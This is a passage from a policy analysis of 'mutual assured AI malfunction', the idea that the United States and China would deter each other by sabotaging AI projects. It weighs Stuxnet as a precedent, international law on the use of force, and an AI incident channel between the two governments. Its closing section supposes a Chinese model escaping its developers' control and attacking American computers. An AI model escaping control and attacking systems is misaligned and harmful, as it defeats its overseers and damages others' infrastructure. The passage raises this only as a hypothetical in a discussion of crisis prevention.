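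MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security advice. It works only while projects remain vulnerable, so its supporters want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher point out that the acceptable range is narrow, because security has to keep out terrorists and criminals but let rival governments in. Guarding American models against theft is the mildest slowing measure available, but it would tend to make them harder to sabotage too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyber defences became very good, only the threat of missiles would remain.

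### Staying below war

In their 2025 critique, Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each government would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Cold War deterrence rested on the opposite condition, in which neither side gained by striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses that condition as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

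V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 910 when π is 10 per cent, but only about 12 when π is 90 per cent. According to the paper, an AI race has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. That may be true once somebody has won, but until then bombing a data centre leaves the rival's nuclear weapons untouched, so D still applies in full.

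This is a strong reason for both governments to hold back, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they think a government might risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on general AI than to prevent another state from gaining one. An American adviser should therefore worry that Washington, as well as Beijing, might be tempted to attack.

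Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race, and that MAIM would make it more orderly. States would discuss their red lines and show displeasure through mild interference before doing anything worse. Such rules would help if states were bound to attack one another's projects anyway. But Mazarr sees no sign that either government is currently inclined to do so, and if he is right, announcing the policy could create the temptation it is meant to control.

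The two parts of the scheme are also hard to reconcile. According to the proposal, sabotage need not be traceable to deter a rival. But mild interference works as a warning only if the rival knows who is responsible. The Chinese engineers might blame a faulty cable or the wrong country.

### Iran: an estimate and an operation

In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iran's nuclear plans. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open. Two years earlier they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to get a bomb. The estimate recorded that some agencies were less sure that the halt covered the whole programme. The estimate has held up well. In 2015 international inspectors concluded that Iran had run a coordinated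 effort until the end of 2003, with some scattered work until 2009.

Many readers nevertheless misunderstood the estimate. A footnote defined the weapons programme as bomb design and secret uranium work, which left out Iran's declared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still enriching uranium, the slow part of making a first bomb. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. A report that Beijing has no superintelligence project could be just as accurate and as easy to misread if Chinese companies were still adding chips and automating their research.

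The New York Times and other press accounts describe a US and Israeli operation to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, which the Times dated to 2006. Neither government has confirmed it. The software, which outside researchers discovered in 2010 and named Stuxnet, made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Washington was apparently trying to slow a programme whose weapons work its own analysts believed had stopped. The case for sabotage rested on what Iran would be able to do later, and officials make the same kind of argument about China's AI.

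Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. MIRI gives the share affected as 11 per cent. If all 9,000 had been running and Iran had needed a year to replace the broken ones, it would have lost about six weeks of production:

0.11 × 52 weeks ≈ 6 weeks

American officials told the newspaper that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years. For the delay to have been that long, the operation must have done far more than break machines, for example by making engineers distrust their equipment and postpone expansion. That is plausible, but outside experts doubted the estimate because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran would have installed without the operation, and the officials who gave the estimate worked for the government that reportedly ran it.

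By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. Its 2015 agreement with six powers cut the number to about 6,000, so negotiation removed about 13 times as many as Stuxnet did. Iran kept to the limits until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the agreement. Supporters of the sabotage can fairly say that it gave negotiators more time.

Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, where intruders wiped tens of thousands of machines in 2012. Revenge for Stuxnet was a likely motive, though not the only possible one.

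Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet did not start a war, which supports their case. The comparison is otherwise less helpful to them, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, nearly two decades after the sabotage reportedly began, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Centrifuges and data centres

An enrichment plant and an AI data centre both contain thousands of specialised machines that few companies can make, and both use a lot of power. Their differences mostly make an attack on AI harder to justify or less effective.

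| | Natanz in 2009 | China's AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One main enrichment plant | Many, including rented ones in other countries |
| What outsiders could count | Inspectors regularly reported the number of centrifuges | Analysts infer the number of chips from cooling equipment |
| What survives an attack | Uranium already enriched | Copies of models and methods, stored anywhere |
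| Other users | Almost none | Companies and the public |
| Legal position | The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching | No treaty or resolution forbids the work |

Outsiders know roughly how many centrifuges Iran lost because inspectors were counting them. American analysts would have nobody inside a Chinese data centre to tell them what an attack on it had achieved.

An attack on a single site may also remove little compute. Huawei's whole Horinger campus has only about 4.5 per cent of the compute inside China, according to figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk. The rental rule in the earlier illustration removed about five times as much. An attack on the one site where a company was training its best model could cause more delay than its share of compute suggests. But the attacker would have to know which site that was, and the company could resume from a saved copy elsewhere.

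Attacks can also make a government more determined to pursue its programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein turned an unfocused nuclear effort into a serious, secret one.

### The legal tests

The United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The ban on threats matters for MAIM because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government therefore cannot avoid the question of whether an attack would be lawful by saying that it hopes never to carry one out.

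Restricting chip exports is usually a lawful unfriendly act rather than a use of force, though it may breach trade agreements. An air strike is a use of force, and so is a cyber operation with comparable physical effects. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial expert guide to the law of cyber operations, treats Stuxnet as a use of force. Software that only spoiled a training run would be harder to classify. It could still be unlawful as coercive interference in another state's affairs, and governments disagree about whether it would also violate sovereignty.

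Self-defence requires an armed attack that has happened or, on a widely held view, is imminent. The classic statement comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers now allow a state to act at its last real opportunity, even if the attack is not due for some time. This view resembles the closing-window argument, but it still requires an attack that the other side has decided to make. A threat that might arise if the rival gained a capability and then chose to use it is not enough. Israel said it had bombed the Osirak reactor to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the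 attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. Norms do change, but an adviser has to apply current law, under which training a model is not an armed attack. If their proposal became law, it would apply to both sides, and China could claim a right to sabotage American laboratories that publicly aim at superintelligence.

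Self-defence must also be proportionate to the threat and necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would be enough. *Countermeasures* are acts that would normally be unlawful, but that a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act to make it stop. Unlike self-defence, they must not involve force. They must also be proportionate to the injury and should be reversible as far as possible. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

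| Test | What an adviser would need to establish about the AI programme |
|---|---|
| Ban on force | What the operation would physically damage, including by accident |
| Imminent attack | That the rival's leaders have decided to attack, have the means, and will leave no later chance to stop them |
| Necessity | That chip rules, better defences or talks could not avert the attack in time |
| Proportionality | What the operation would disable, for how long, and who else depends on it |
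| Countermeasures | Which international obligation the rival government has broken, and that the act was the government's and not just a company's |

Almost none of the public evidence about Chinese AI is relevant to these tests. Chip counts and benchmark scores give some indication of China's capabilities, but not of whether it has decided to attack. The distillation campaigns seem to offer stronger grounds for countermeasures, but they mainly involve companies breaking other companies' terms of service. American agencies wrote only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, and a government is not responsible for a company's conduct just because it knows about it. An adviser recommending force in December 2026 would need secret evidence of a different kind, such as an order to prepare an attack.

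### Lowering the danger without force

Much of the danger comes from what each government fears the other will do with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. One difficulty they see is that a country with overwhelming power may see little harm in breaking a promise that would hurt it to break today. Another is that a president may make the promise sincerely but have a successor who doesn't intend to keep it.

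If China were certain that the United States would soon dominate it and wanted to, Patell and Guest think that little could reassure it. But Beijing is probably unsure whether AI can give anyone such power, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would use it that way. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 30, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, and would consider a preventive attack if the combined risk rose above 5 per cent:

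0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

If restraint lowers the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined risk falls to 4.5 per cent. Washington only has to bring the fear below the point at which an attack looks worthwhile, which does not require proving itself harmless.

Their proposals include public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty in the documents that govern how models behave, and checks on who in government may use the most powerful systems. They also propose *foreclosure guarantees*, which are more speculative and would make domination difficult or impossible even for a president who wanted it. American officials have been undermining the easiest of these measures by talking about keeping as large a lead as possible. Even a perfect promise not to dominate would not address another fear, that American developers will lose control of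 a system that then harms everyone.

Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would combine this with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all resilience, meaning stronger cyber defences, protected infrastructure, and data centres that are harder to find or destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to restrict its pace. Resilience has the great advantage of helping even if analysts misjudge how close the rival is, since a patched power grid is useful whether Chinese models are two months behind or twelve.

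This plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it arrived suddenly, dispersing and hiding data centres would make it harder for anyone to see the danger or agree on limits. In its analysis, MIRI prefers to set limits earlier, on chipmaking and large concentrations of compute, which governments can monitor more easily. Both countries would have to accept these limits, which would delay some of AI's benefits.

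During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover testing models before release and keeping humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

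A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a government has reasons to hide an embarrassing accident, and a vague threshold gives it an excuse not to report one. A channel also works only if both sides answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) ends with the sensible advice that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

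The channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war that began with a mistake, though it will not slow Chinese AI. For example, a Chinese model might escape its developers' control and attack American computers, leaving Washington minutes to decide whether Beijing had ordered the attack. The channel costs little and needs no proof of what Chinese leaders intend, so analysts already have good enough evidence to recommend it. Sabotage would make it much less useful. If the Chinese operator reported that a model was behaving strangely, and American agencies had secretly interfered with that model, Washington would have to admit it or lie over a channel it had set up to prevent misunderstandings.
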